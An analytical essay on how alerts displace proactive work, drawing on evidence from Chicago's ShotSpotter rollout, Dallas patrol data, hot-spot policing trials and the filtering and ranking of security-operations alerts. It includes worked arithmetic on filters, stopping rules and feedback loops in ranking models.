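Hot-spot policing concentrates officers on small places with a disproportionate share of crime. *Filaments of crime* cites a Minneapolis study in which about 3.3% of street addresses produced more than half of the calls to police, and a randomised trial in which foot patrols reduced violent crime by 23% in the targeted places. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick and Gorr, 2020) describes a 12-month test in Pittsburgh of patrols at places where a model predicted serious violence each week. The places covered 0.5% of the city. Fitzpatrick and Gorr found that the patrols prevented crime without excessive arrests of racial minorities, and they stress that this depended on officers taking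 a community-oriented approach.

If these results hold elsewhere, an hour of patrol is more useful at a well-chosen address than on an aimless drive. Somebody has to choose the address and send an officer there, and that kind of supervision was missing in Baltimore. More alerts would do much less harm if they displaced only aimless driving than if they displaced these visits.

Sarit Weisburd's *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention* (2021) complicates this conclusion. It uses the exact locations of Dallas's patrol cars throughout 2009. Weisburd studied occasions when calls elsewhere drew cars out of the beats they were covering. Directly comparing places with more and fewer police would be misleading, because departments send officers where crime is high. A 10% fall in police presence in the beat the cars had left led to a 7% rise in crime there.

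This is close to the harm that the displacement view predicts, since answering a call in one place left another less protected. It also suggests that officers may prevent crime just by driving around their own beat, so time that looks idle in a workload study may have value. But the result depends on calls elsewhere being otherwise unrelated to crime in the beat the officer left. A hot Saturday night, for instance, could raise both, so the analysis has to account for such factors. The direction of the estimate is consistent across versions, but its size is uncertain. A seminar abstract by Weisburd (2015) put the rise in crime at 1.2 to 2.5%, and another draft by Weisburd put it at 4.6%.

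Verlaan questions whether proactive hours are worth more than reactive ones. Seven proactive strategies, including hot-spot policing, average 38 experimental or quasi-experimental studies each, but no systematic review has covered how well rapid response or investigation solves or prevents crime. Verlaan traces this imbalance to the Maryland Report, a 1997 report to the US Congress that dismissed rapid response as ineffective and called further tests a waste of money. The report's own rules required at least two studies that met a minimum standard of design for that verdict, and Verlaan shows that the studies it cited did not meet that requirement.

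Some of the old data suggest that responding quickly helps. For burglaries in Kansas City that someone saw or interrupted, the chance of a response-related arrest was 80% when officers arrived within one minute and 17% when they took ten minutes. These percentages are rough because the city's data contained only 27 response-related arrests across all serious crimes.

Verlaan also complains that hot-spot studies seldom count what police stop doing elsewhere. In the Amsterdam trial, crime-related calls in the target area fell 23% relative to comparison neighbourhoods, but they did not fall across the police team's whole territory. Verlaan suspects that repeat offenders moved. Some hot-spot gains may therefore be smaller than they look, and an hour spent answering a genuine burglary call may be worth as much as an hour of patrol. This defence of answering calls doesn't extend to false alarms,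 where a fast response catches nobody. Moskos counted 94% of the Eastern District's alarm calls as needing no police response.

### Protected time

If supervision is the limit, the natural remedy is to protect some hours for proactive work and tell people how to use them. But taking two people off alerts in the ten-person team would leave the other eight with 64 hours. That would cover the original 60 hours of alerts but fall 11 hours short after the increase to 75. Protected time is enough by itself only if the team has slack. Otherwise, managers also have to add staff or let some alerts go unanswered.

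Police forces often protect time by creating a separate team. The Home Office survey compared departments with "neighbourhood" in their names with all departments.

| Share of working time | Neighbourhood departments | All departments |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patrol | 18.1% | 6.7% |
| Community involvement | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Crime prevention activities | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Intelligence gathering | 1.6% | 2.9% |
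| Specific crimes and safety incidents | 35.0% | 46.9% |

Neighbourhood departments spent nearly three times as large a share of their time on patrol, but incidents still took up more than a third of their hours. The comparison doesn't show whether other teams had to take on more calls as a result. In Amsterdam, officers outside the trial complained that they were doing the work in the rest of the territory, and the complaints hurt the participants' morale.

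*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes the company's 50% cap on the time its site reliability engineers spend on operational work. These engineers keep Google's services running and respond when they fail. Operational work covers alerts, support tickets and manual tasks, and the rest of their time is for engineering projects, many of which prevent future failures or automate the response. When a team exceeds the cap, managers can hand the excess work back to the developers who built the service, which relieves the team and gives the developers a reason to fix whatever is causing the alerts.

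The book also reports that engineers in Google's quarterly surveys estimated spending an average of about 33% of their time on manual, repetitive operational work, though some reported 80%. The average shows that the limit is achievable, but not that it protects the busiest engineers. Police cannot usually return work to its source as Google does. The nearest equivalent is verified response, under which officers attend a burglar alarm only after somebody has confirmed that there is a problem.

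*GstLAL O4 Online Results* (Adhicary, Baral et al., 2026) describes running software that searches for gravitational waves as data arrive from the detectors. Each week three people, one of them a trainee, monitored the system and answered alerts about failed computing jobs and possible detections. Urgent tasks took priority during busy shifts, and documentation sometimes fell behind.

The team found that assigning a problem that needed a lasting fix to one person worked better than sharing it among several responders. Reducing that person's alert duties let them concentrate on the cause. The team set no fixed percentage and reports no timings. Because the person got sole responsibility and lighter duties together, clear assignment may have helped as much as the extra time.

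## The view that machine filtering and ranking give the time back

Protected time works only for a team with some slack. Advocates of machine filtering and ranking think software can create that slack by closing most alerts before anyone sees them and putting the rest in order. Elastic's *How to reduce alert overload in defence SOCs*, a vendor's page for security operations centres, makes the usual claim that software frees teams from responding by hand to every spike in the data, which gives them room for threat hunting. This is a sales pitch, not evidence, but simple arithmetic supports the first half of the claim.

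### What a filter does to staff time

Suppose a security team's systems record 10,000 events a day, 10 of which are attacks. The detector flags 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. It raises 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so its precision is about 8%. At 20 minutes each, investigating the alerts takes about 36 hours, nearly half of the 80 hours that the ten-person team has in a shift.

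Catching more attacks would barely change these figures. A detector that flagged all 10 would raise 110 alerts, with a precision of 9%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% would cut the alerts to 59 and the work to about 20 hours, and raise precision to 15%. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, because attacks are so rare.

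Suppose the team adds a filter that keeps 95% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. About 19 alerts remain, nearly half of them real, and they take 6 hours. The team saves 30 hours a day, and its alert load in the priority queue drops from 0.45 to 0.08. But it loses a real alert about every second day, on top of the one attack a day that the detector misses. The saving would be about 23 hours a day at 15 minutes per alert, which Rao (2024), in *After the Breach*, gives as an example of an analyst's time budget.

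Ndichu and colleagues describe how developers commonly build such filters by training a model on analysts' past decisions, using details such as an alert's type, its source, the time of day and the importance of the machine concerned. The model scores each new alert, and the software hides any that score below a cut-off the developers choose. A higher cut-off saves analysts more time but hides more real attacks. Organisations typically accept losing under 2% of real alerts, which in the example would be one every five or six days.

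*REFINE* (2026), a method for training a triage agent, sets a stricter condition. The software may dismiss alerts only if it misses no threats, since a false alert left open merely stays in the human queue. But no test can prove that a filter never misses a threat. If a filter kept all 300 real alerts in a test, its true loss rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, and this team would need a month to collect 300. Losses can also be far larger than 5%. In a simulation from Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of the false alerts but also 31 to 44% of the attacks.

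### Why ranking needs a stopping rule

Without the filter, clearing all 109 alerts takes 36 hours in any order, so ranking changes only how soon analysts reach the real ones. In a random order, they would reach the average real alert after about 18 hours of work, while a perfect ranking would let them reach all nine in the first three hours. Ranking would therefore give intruders less time to do damage without giving analysts more time to hunt.

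Teams often stop partway through their alerts without having decided where to stop. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the vendor Vectra AI, in which 63% of alerts went unaddressed. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who cope with constant false alerts by suppressing whole categories or skimming by severity. Severity labels can be a poor guide. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 16 of 18 on-call engineers surveyed at Huawei Cloud agreed that misleading severity labels made alerts harder to diagnose. Engineers waste time on trivial alerts labeled too severe and can miss important ones labeled too mild.

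A deliberate stopping rule compares the next alert with the best other use of the time. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, developed one for people reading down a ranked list of documents, such as patent examiners looking for earlier inventions. Under existing rules, readers continue until they have found a fixed share of the relevant documents, a target that comes from lawsuits in which one side must give documents to the other. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule has them continue only while the next document is worth more than it costs to read. In their illustration, reading a document costs £5 of staff time and finding a relevant one is worth £200. On those figures alone, the reader should stop once the chance that the next document is relevant falls below 2.5%. The full rule also accounts for how likely the document is to change the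 reader's decision.

For alerts, the relevant cost is the proactive work that the analyst could do instead. Let p be the chance that the next alert is real, V the value of catching an attack, t the hours an alert takes and h the value of an hour of proactive work. The analyst should continue while

pV / t > h

Suppose a ranking model sorts the 109 alerts as follows.

| Place in the list | Real alerts a day | Staff hours | Real alerts per hour |
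|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.50 |
| 11–30 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| 31–60 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 0.08 |
| 61–109 | 0.2 | 16.3 | 0.01 |

Suppose also that hunters find one attack in every 50 hours, or 0.02 an hour, and that an attack is worth the same however the team finds it. The team should then stop after about 60 alerts. It would miss one real alert every five days, but hunters would gain 16 hours a day, enough to find an attack about every three days. If the team gave hunting no value, h would be zero and analysts following the rule would work to the bottom of the list. Hunters find the easiest attacks first, so each further hour of hunting is worth less, and the team should answer a few more alerts before it stops.

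The rule is hard to apply. Few organisations record how much proactive work they do, let alone what it finds, so h is usually a guess. The estimates of p are least reliable near the bottom of the list, where analysts have opened few alerts. An attacker who knows roughly where analysts stop can also try to keep the alerts they trigger below that point.

### Why the work may come back

Sceptics expect a rebound, in which organisations use the saved hours to handle more alerts, much as cheaper fuel leads people to drive further. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, stated the general idea as a law, that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". Woods drew on observational studies of people at work and quoted a review of military equipment from the Gulf War. Designers had meant much of that equipment to ease the burden on operators,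 but leaders used it to ask more of them. The law gives no rate, so a manager cannot use it to predict whether a tenth of the saved time will disappear or all of it.

The most direct way to lose the saved time is to make the detectors more sensitive. Once a filter hides nine in ten false alerts, a manager can accept a setting that produces ten times as many. Suppose the new setting catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless events. The detector now raises about 1,009 alerts and the filter passes 109 of them, the same number as before the team had a filter, so analysts again spend 36 hours on alerts.

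This can be the right choice. With the sensitive setting, 9.4 real alerts a day reach the team, compared with 8.55 when it used the filter with the old setting. Hunters would have to find an attack every 35 hours to do as well with the 30 saved hours. If they need 50 hours, as assumed above, the manager would be right to choose the sensitive detector, and proactive work would gain nothing from the filter.

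Growth can use up the time without any such decision. In Canale's simulation, making the fleet of monitored machines ten times larger halved the share of attacks that a team could find within a fixed limit on false alarms. New uses for the tool have the same effect. In a May 2026 blog post about its own security team, Anthropic reported that its triage software now processes thousands of low-confidence signals that staff previously had no time to examine. This increases coverage and may catch things that hunters would otherwise have looked for, but the work still starts from an alert. The company described having its software hunt for suspicious patterns as a future aim.

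Someone also has to check for attacks that the filter wrongly hides. The filter in the example hides about 90 alerts a day. If analysts open a random tenth of them, they spend 3 hours a day on this check, half as long as they spend on the alerts that the filter passes. They find a wrongly hidden attack about once every 22 days, or about 16 a year, which is enough only for a rough estimate of the loss rate.

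*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes a statistical method for a similar problem in hospitals. When software advises a doctor to skip a blood test and the doctor agrees, nobody learns what the result would have been. The paper proposes withholding a random share of the alerts and giving the resulting cases extra weight to represent the ones nobody observed. If analysts checked one in ten hidden alerts, each attack they found would count as ten.

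Software can do some of the checking. Panther, a security vendor, describes a system at its customer Tealium in which one tier of AI triages alerts, another audits the result, and a third passes the case to a person if the first two disagree or are not confident enough. This saves staff time only to the extent that the tiers make different mistakes. Tealium has five people who respond to anomalies around the clock without a night shift.

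An organisation can also use the savings from Tealium's arrangement to cut staff. The filter would increase the ten-person team's time left after alerts from 44 hours to 74. If managers then cut four posts, the remaining six people would have 48 hours in total, or 42 after alerts. The team would have slightly less time for proactive work than it had before the filter, even though the filter worked as its designers intended.

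### Looking only where the machine points

Even when people keep their hours for proactive work, they may spend them differently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. These are errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. A hunter who starts each morning with the machines that the software scored highest risks errors of omission. The time is recorded as hunting, but the hunter is searching where the alerts already look.

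In earlier laboratory experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people looking for cancers on breast X-rays found more when software marked the right place, but missed far more when it marked the wrong place or nothing at all. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched each image before the marks appeared. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them on only 34% of images.

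The volunteers had no training in reading X-rays, and one image in ten contained a cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening. But Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who expected marks to appear later examined less of the image on their first look. The results suggest that hunters should choose where to search before they open the ranked queue.

### What ranking models need from proactive work

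A model trained on analysts' decisions can learn only from cases that somebody has examined. If an analyst mistakenly closes an alert about a real attack, the attack enters the training data as harmless. If an attack raises no alert, or the filter hides it, it doesn't enter the data at all unless someone finds it another way. Over time, the range of attacks the model recognizes narrows to the kinds it already ranks highly.

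*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves how extreme this effect can become in a simple model of a police force that sends one officer to one of two areas each day. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball to choose the area and puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the officer goes only to B in the long run, although A has nearly as much crime. If the two areas have the same rate, the long-run split depends on luck and the starting number of balls.

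Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. In the formula Ensign and colleagues derive, if reports carry half the weight in the data, area A gets about 46% of visits, close to its 48% share of crime. If they carry only 5%, A gets 29%. Intruders in a computer network try not to be noticed, so a security team receives few reports from victims and is probably nearer the 5% case. Hunters' finds could also weaken the loop, if the hunters do not use the model to choose where to look.

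The US tax agency, the IRS, runs random audits separately from the audits its ranking model helps choose. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency picks about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for nearly line-by-line audits. It trains the model on the results of these audits, not on those of audits chosen with the model's help. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) counts 71,900 random audits over the five years from 2010 to 2014 and 791,900 risk-selected audits in 2014 alone, so roughly one audit in fifty was random.

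Henderson and colleagues used past random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted gain raised plenty of money but gave a badly biased estimate of how much tax people underreport overall. Auditing a small number of returns at random greatly reduced the bias. So a ranking model can look successful on the cases it selects while giving a poor picture of the rest, and finding out takes only a little random checking.

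A security team can't rely on random checks as a tax agency can, because attacks are much rarer than mistakes on tax returns. In the worked example, about 9,900 events a day raise no alert, and one of them is an attack. At 20 minutes an event, random checking would take about 3,300 hours to find it. Hunters who found it in 50 hours would be 66 times as efficient. Hunters look for what they can imagine, so their finds are not a random sample, and a model trained on those finds will share some of the hunters' blind spots. But apart from reports from outsiders, these finds are almost the only source of examples of attacks that the detectors missed.

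Managers have a reason to protect hunting even if they care only about how well the alert system works. If they cut hunting because the filter saves time, the model receives fewer examples of new kinds of attack and its ranking gradually gets worse. The team's records may not show the decline, because the people who would have found the missed attacks are no longer looking.

### What each side predicts

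Advocates, unlike sceptics, expect a lasting increase in proactive work of nearly all the hours saved. In the example, that is close to 30 hours a day with the filter, minus the time spent checking it, and about 16 with a ranked queue that analysts stop working through after 60 alerts.

Sceptics expect time spent on alerts to fall when the software arrives, then climb back over the following months as managers adjust detectors, add new sources of alerts or leave posts empty. Proactive hours would end up roughly where they began, with each analyst handling more alerts or fewer analysts handling the same number. People who emphasise supervision would expect alert hours to stay low, but proactive hours to rise only where someone directed how the time saved was used.

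A study could distinguish between these accounts by recording alert hours, proactive hours, staffing and detector settings for about a year, before and after the change. It would need a comparison team without the software, because alert volume may grow anyway. If the team's alert hours went back up to 36 while the comparison team's rose from 36 to 70, the filter would have saved a lot of time, even though the team had no more time for hunting than before. The study should also record hunting that starts from the machine's scores separately from other hunting, because only the other hunting can show what the ranking misses.

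## Gunshot detection and police time in Chicago and other cities

Chicago's police switched on gunshot sensors in 12 of the city's 22 districts. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) compared districts with and without the sensors to estimate how the alerts affected other police work. It found that officers took longer to reach people who had called 911 about something else. The study measured those delays and the arrests that followed, not the time officers spent on proactive work, so it tests only part of the claim that alerts displace other police work.

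### How an alert became a top-priority dispatch

Chicago used ShotSpotter, a system sold by the company SoundThinking. Microphones on buildings and lampposts pick up loud bangs. Software selects those that resemble gunfire and estimates where each came from by comparing when the sound reached different microphones. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording and discards false alarms. The alert typically reaches the police within a minute of the sound, according to *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a review for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank (VerBruggen 2025).

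Each police department decides how urgently to respond to gunshot alerts. According to a 2024 draft of the Chicago study, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), staff in a police support centre passed the location and number of shots to the city's dispatchers, who had to send an officer immediately. The city gave every alert Priority 1, even one for a single bang that no resident had reported. This was the same rank as a 911 call about an imminent threat of death, injury or major property damage. Only rare cases, such as officers calling for help, ranked higher.

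Dispatchers looked first for a car assigned to the neighbourhood where the alert occurred, then for specialist and supervising officers in the district, and finally for the closest available unit. They rarely sent anyone from another district, so each district had to handle nearly all of its own alerts.

At the scene, officers searched within 25 metres of the estimated location for victims, witnesses and evidence. This took 20 minutes on average, compared with about 65 minutes for gun-related 911 calls before the sensors arrived. Once the sensors covered all 12 districts, there were about 70 alerts a day, which would have taken 23 officer-hours if one officer had answered each. Records from 2019 to 2023 show that more than three officers usually went, which brings the total to about 75 hours a day.

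### Longer waits for other callers

Topper and Ferrazares used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If waits rose by 90 seconds in districts with sensors and by 30 seconds in districts without them, the estimated effect of the sensors would be 60 seconds. This assumes that waits in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sensors. Chicago introduced the sensors in stages between January 2017 and May 2018, beginning with the most violent districts, so each district could also serve as a comparison until its own sensors went live.

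The published paper used data from 2016 to 2022. It found that, for calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer after the sensors arrived, officers reached the scene 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

The 2024 draft, which covers about 3.6 million Priority 1 calls and has nearly identical percentages, reports the delays in seconds. Dispatchers normally took just under five minutes to find an officer, and the sensors added 64 seconds. Officers normally arrived about 13 minutes after the call, and the sensors added 103 seconds. About 40 seconds of the delay therefore came after dispatch. Officers' trips became longer, although Topper and Ferrazares had considered that alerts might shorten them by drawing officers towards places with more crime.

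Arrests, already rare at 2.5 for every 100 Priority 1 calls, fell by about 0.23 per 100. Officers also reported more often that they had found nobody at the scene, and less often that they had restored the peace, as one would expect if they were arriving too late. These reports are only suggestive, because officers choose the codes for each call's outcome themselves and may not choose carefully.

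An average district had 73 Priority 1 calls a day, so a fall of 0.23 arrests per 100 calls across 12 districts means about two fewer arrests a day. From 2019 to 2022, about 2.2% of gunshot alerts led to an arrest, or 1.5 arrests a day at 70 alerts a day. Residents had also reported some of those shootings, so officers would have made some of the arrests without the sensors. On this rough estimate, the alerts probably prevented at least as many arrests as they produced, though an arrest for a shooting may matter more than one for a lesser crime.

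### Whether the alerts caused the delays

If alerts caused the delays by keeping officers busy, the delays should be longer when fewer officers are on duty. Topper and Ferrazares split each district's days into those with officer-hours above the median and those below it.

| Days compared | Added wait for dispatch | Added wait for arrival |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 64 seconds (23%) | 103 seconds (13%) |
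| More officers on duty | 35 seconds (14%) | 60 seconds (8%) |
| Fewer officers on duty | 85 seconds (27%) | 138 seconds (17%) |

Sensors sent far more alerts in the evening and at night than between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. In the evening, officers arrived nearly three minutes later than they would have without the sensors, but the sensors had almost no effect on arrival times during the day.

The draft also compared days within the districts that already had sensors. Each extra alert in a district was associated with an average of 6 more seconds before dispatch and 8 more before arrival for that day's Priority 1 calls. This helps rule out other changes that coincided with the installation of the sensors as the cause. But violent days produce both more alerts and more 911 calls, and this comparison did not adjust for the number of calls, so some of the 6 seconds may come from the violence itself.

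Even if the 6-second estimate is accurate, it accounts for only a little over half of the main result. Districts with sensors had about six alerts a day, which would add 37 of the 64 seconds. The rest could come from alerts that arrive in bursts, a small error in either estimate, or something else that changed in those districts.

The support centres do not seem to have caused the delay before dispatch, although they opened an average of about ten weeks before the sensors went live and brought in software that predicted where crime would occur. When Topper and Ferrazares accounted for the centres, the estimated delay rose to 75 seconds. Accounting for the introduction of body cameras made little difference.

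A more serious weakness of the arrival figures is that officers failed to report their arrival on about 45% of calls, and the missing share rose by nearly four percentage points once a district had sensors. Topper and Ferrazares suspect that hurried officers skipped the report. If so, the missing arrivals may be the slowest, and the true delay would be longer than 103 seconds. They could check this only indirectly, by showing that delays before dispatch were about the same whether or not the arrival time was missing. The 22% figure for dispatch is more reliable than the 13% figure for arrival because every call had a dispatch time.

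The result also depends on the ten districts that never got sensors. When Topper and Ferrazares left them out in their draft, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which they attribute to losing about half the sample. But after May 2018 these were the only districts without sensors, and they were generally less violent, so a later change that hit violent districts harder could look like an effect of the sensors. The rise in gun violence in 2020 is an obvious candidate, although leaving out that year barely changed the results.

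### How a small alert load could cause long delays

VerBruggen, who is broadly sympathetic to the technology, points out that 75 hours a day comes to only about 12 minutes a month for each Chicago officer. Even the districts that had sensors each spent only about six of their roughly 1,300 officer-hours a day on alerts, or half of 1%. It is surprising that such a small load could make dispatch 22% slower.

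One explanation comes from queueing theory. Many of those 1,300 hours belong to officers who are in meetings, writing reports or doing jobs that do not involve answering calls. If only a quarter belong to officers whom dispatchers can send, and 911 calls already fill 90% of that quarter, alerts would raise the load to 92%. For a single worker with random arrivals, this lengthens the average wait by 28%. The wait would grow more at night, when most alerts arrive.

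If this explanation is right, alerts would have little proactive work to displace, because officers whose calls fill 90% of their time have almost no uncommitted time. If they had more free time, a 2-point rise in load would be too small to explain the delay. At a load of 50%, for example, it would lengthen the wait by only 8%. The long delays in Chicago may therefore have occurred mostly in the places and hours where proactive work had already disappeared.

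The draft's staffing estimate shows how uncertain these relationships are. Under that estimate, Chicago would need 36% more officers, or about 58 more a day in each district, to remove the arrival delay. Those officers would work about 465 hours to offset six hours of alerts. This mismatch suggests that the calculation underestimates how much an extra officer helps. Commanders may put more officers on duty when they expect a busy day, which would make extra staff look less useful than they are. The advice to add officers when adding alerts is more credible than the estimate of how many are needed.

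### Proactive work in Chicago

The delays to 911 calls provide some indirect evidence about proactive work. If officers dropped patrols and other unrequested tasks first, as the displacement view holds, callers would wait longer only once that time had run out. The longer waits therefore suggest that alerts had used up officers' free time in some hours. But the dispatch data cannot show whether officers had been using that time for useful patrol.

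The same view predicts that less urgent work suffers more. Chicago's data allow a partial test, because dispatchers also handle Priority 2 calls, where a quick response may change the outcome, and Priority 3 calls, where a reasonable delay makes no difference. The draft found clear delays to Priority 2 calls. The estimated delays to Priority 3 calls were also positive, but the delay before dispatch was not statistically significant. Priority 3 callers normally waited nearly 17 minutes for a dispatch, and the wait varied widely, so an extra minute would be hard to detect. These results do not clearly show that delays grew as urgency fell, and they do not cover proactive work, which ranks below even Priority 3 calls.

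*Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring officer-initiated activity. It tested how closely arrests and police stops in Chicago followed gunshot alerts, compared with 911 calls about shots. Another article on the research, *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, reports no more enforcement after alerts than after 911 calls. However, a stop made near a gunshot alert is part of the response to it, so the study does not show whether officers made fewer stops elsewhere, or spent less time at hot spots, because they were answering alerts.

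The predictive software in the support centres was meant to direct proactive patrol. According to research cited in the Chicago draft, it changed patrol patterns in only two districts, which the draft attributes to commanders or officers ignoring its suggestions. This fits the supervision view, because officers in most districts did not follow the new patrol plan even though managers had paid for one. It is unclear whether the commanders or officers ignored the suggestions because they lacked time or interest.

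Sarit Weisburd's study of Dallas directly measured police presence as calls elsewhere drew patrol cars away from their beats. A similar study of gunshot alerts could use vehicle locations to compare the time cars spent at known hot spots before and after the sensors were installed. It would also need dispatch records of events that officers started themselves, and a check on whether busy officers had merely stopped logging them.

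### Workload in other cities

*Firearm Shootings and the Police Response* (2024) measured the extra work that alerts created for police in Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, California, whereas the Chicago figures measure how alerts affected other callers. It found that after detection systems were installed, police in all three cities received about twice as many notifications of gunfire and spent two to three times as much staff time on them. If notifications doubled and the time tripled, each notification took 50% longer on average. In Chicago, by contrast, officers finished with alerts faster than with 911 calls about guns.

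VerBruggen describes three levels of response that could explain part of the difference. Some departments only drive past and look for victims or fleeing suspects. Others search on foot for shell casings and leave contact cards for possible witnesses, and a third group also sends any casings quickly to a national ballistics database. More thorough searches find more evidence but increase the alert load, even with the same sensors and number of bangs. The three-city study shows that the load rose, but not which work officers gave up to handle it.

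Evidence from Detroit seems to contradict the evidence from Chicago. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, by Davis et al., compared areas that got sensors in March 2021 with areas that got them in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322%, but neither police travel times nor the share of cases solved changed significantly.

But travel time excludes the wait for a free officer, which accounted for most of the delay in Chicago. If Detroit's dispatchers took longer to find someone, travel time would not show it. Davis and colleagues also found that other Priority 1 calls fell by 10.4%, which would have freed some officers to answer alerts. They report weak evidence that violent crime fell by 6.5% and that nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%. Neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level, so neither is good evidence for or against the system.

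The rise in recorded gunshot calls may also overstate the rise in work if alerts and 911 calls about the same shooting are recorded separately. Detroit's police chief wrote in the Detroit Free Press (*Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy*, 2026) that only 24.5% of alerts in 2025 had no matching 911 call. In Chicago, about 75% of alerts in 2024 had no matching call, so the same number of alerts would have created much more new work there than in Detroit.

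Residents may also call 911 less often. A researcher from the three-city study told Carolina Public Press that people become less likely to report gunfire when they assume the police already know about it. Tian An Wong, who worked on another study of Detroit, told BridgeDetroit that 911 calls about gunshots initially fell by 47% in areas with sensors but recovered after about a year. Alerts add less work when they replace calls than when they come in addition to them, so a study that covered only the first few months could underestimate the long-term workload.

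In a one-year pilot covering part of Durham, North Carolina, two cars went to each alert, and gunshot notifications in the area more than doubled. But VerBruggen cites the evaluation's finding that calls at the same priority rose by only about 2% across the city, which its researchers did not consider a large burden. That citywide figure spreads the pilot's extra work over officers who never answered an alert.

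The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined 940 gunshot alerts from June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings, found 47 to be unfounded, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. They spent 426.9 hours on the 818 alerts they did not confirm, or about 31 minutes each. If they responded in pairs, the total was twice as many officer-hours. The department did not track this time or its cost.

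VerBruggen divides the same hours among New York's 34,000 officers and gets about one minute per officer per month. That average is a fair answer to the claim that alerts are ruining the department's budget, but it is less useful for a precinct on a Saturday night, when two officers who spend half an hour looking for casings are unavailable for anything else. Neither figure measures what the officers would otherwise have done.

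The audit's 13% may understate the sensors' precision, because an unconfirmed alert may still have come from a real shot. A shooter can pick up the casings or use a revolver, which does not eject them. The police department objected to judging the system by confirmed shootings at all. But the visit takes officers half an hour whether or not the gunfire was real.

In a randomised trial by Ratcliffe and colleagues (2018), listed by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, sensors raised gunshot notifications by 259% without a significant increase in incidents that police could confirm. Most of the additional work therefore led to no additional confirmed gunfire.

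### What police gain from the alerts

Defenders of gunshot detection stress that it gets officers to gunfire sooner. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites six studies that support this claim. In Camden, New Jersey, police took 3.7 minutes to reach gunshot victims when the system was activated and 5.4 minutes otherwise. In Durham, median response times improved by 1.2 minutes more in the pilot area than elsewhere. In Kansas City, Missouri, alerts reached the police an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident.

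These studies compare alerts with calls about gunfire, so they don't contradict Topper and Ferrazares, who measured calls about other things. In the three-city study, most of the time saved was between the notification and the assignment of an officer, not during the drive. If dispatchers put alerts ahead of other calls, they would probably respond to alerts faster and leave some other callers waiting.

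The largest evaluation, *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), used location data from patrol cars in Kansas City and Chicago. The US National Institute of Justice funded it. Officers responding to alerts stopped closer to the scene than officers responding to 911 calls. For reports of shots fired, they also arrived faster, by about 124 seconds in Kansas City and 10 seconds in Chicago. But these times were measured from when a car came within 500 metres of the location, so they leave out the wait for an officer and most of the drive.

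Piza and colleagues found that police in Kansas City collected 30.4% more ballistic evidence in the area with sensors than in a weighted comparison area. The sensors did not lead to more solved cases or fewer shooting victims in either Kansas City or Chicago. The Chicago draft likewise found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or gun victims, even though police sent far more officers to gunfire.

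The argument that gunshot detection saves lives rests more on reaching the wounded quickly than on preventing shootings. SoundThinking cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab analysis that compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. After the sensors went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side that had them. The overall death rate was 17%. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in the covered districts in 2023, this difference amounts to about 85 lives a year. The researchers estimated a roughly three in four chance that the technology was saving lives on this scale, and published the analysis as a newspaper opinion article.

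Saving 85 lives a year would easily justify the system, but other results make that estimate hard to accept. It implies about seven lives saved a year in each of the 12 districts. VerBruggen reports that one of Piza's studies, with data up to 2019, estimated the effect in each covered district at between 0.7 fewer and 2.5 more fatal shootings in total. The estimate of 85 covers a later period and uses a different method, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

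Delays may also lead to deaths. Police took 69 seconds longer to arrive at calls that involved emergency medical services, according to the Chicago draft. Ambulance crews in Chicago wait for the police if the scene might be dangerous. The draft cites research in which each extra minute of emergency response raised deaths by 8 to 17%. That research measured medical response times, and a police delay matters only when a crew is waiting, so multiplying the two figures would not give a valid estimate of deaths. But a count of lives saved by faster responses to gunfire should subtract any lost through slower responses elsewhere.

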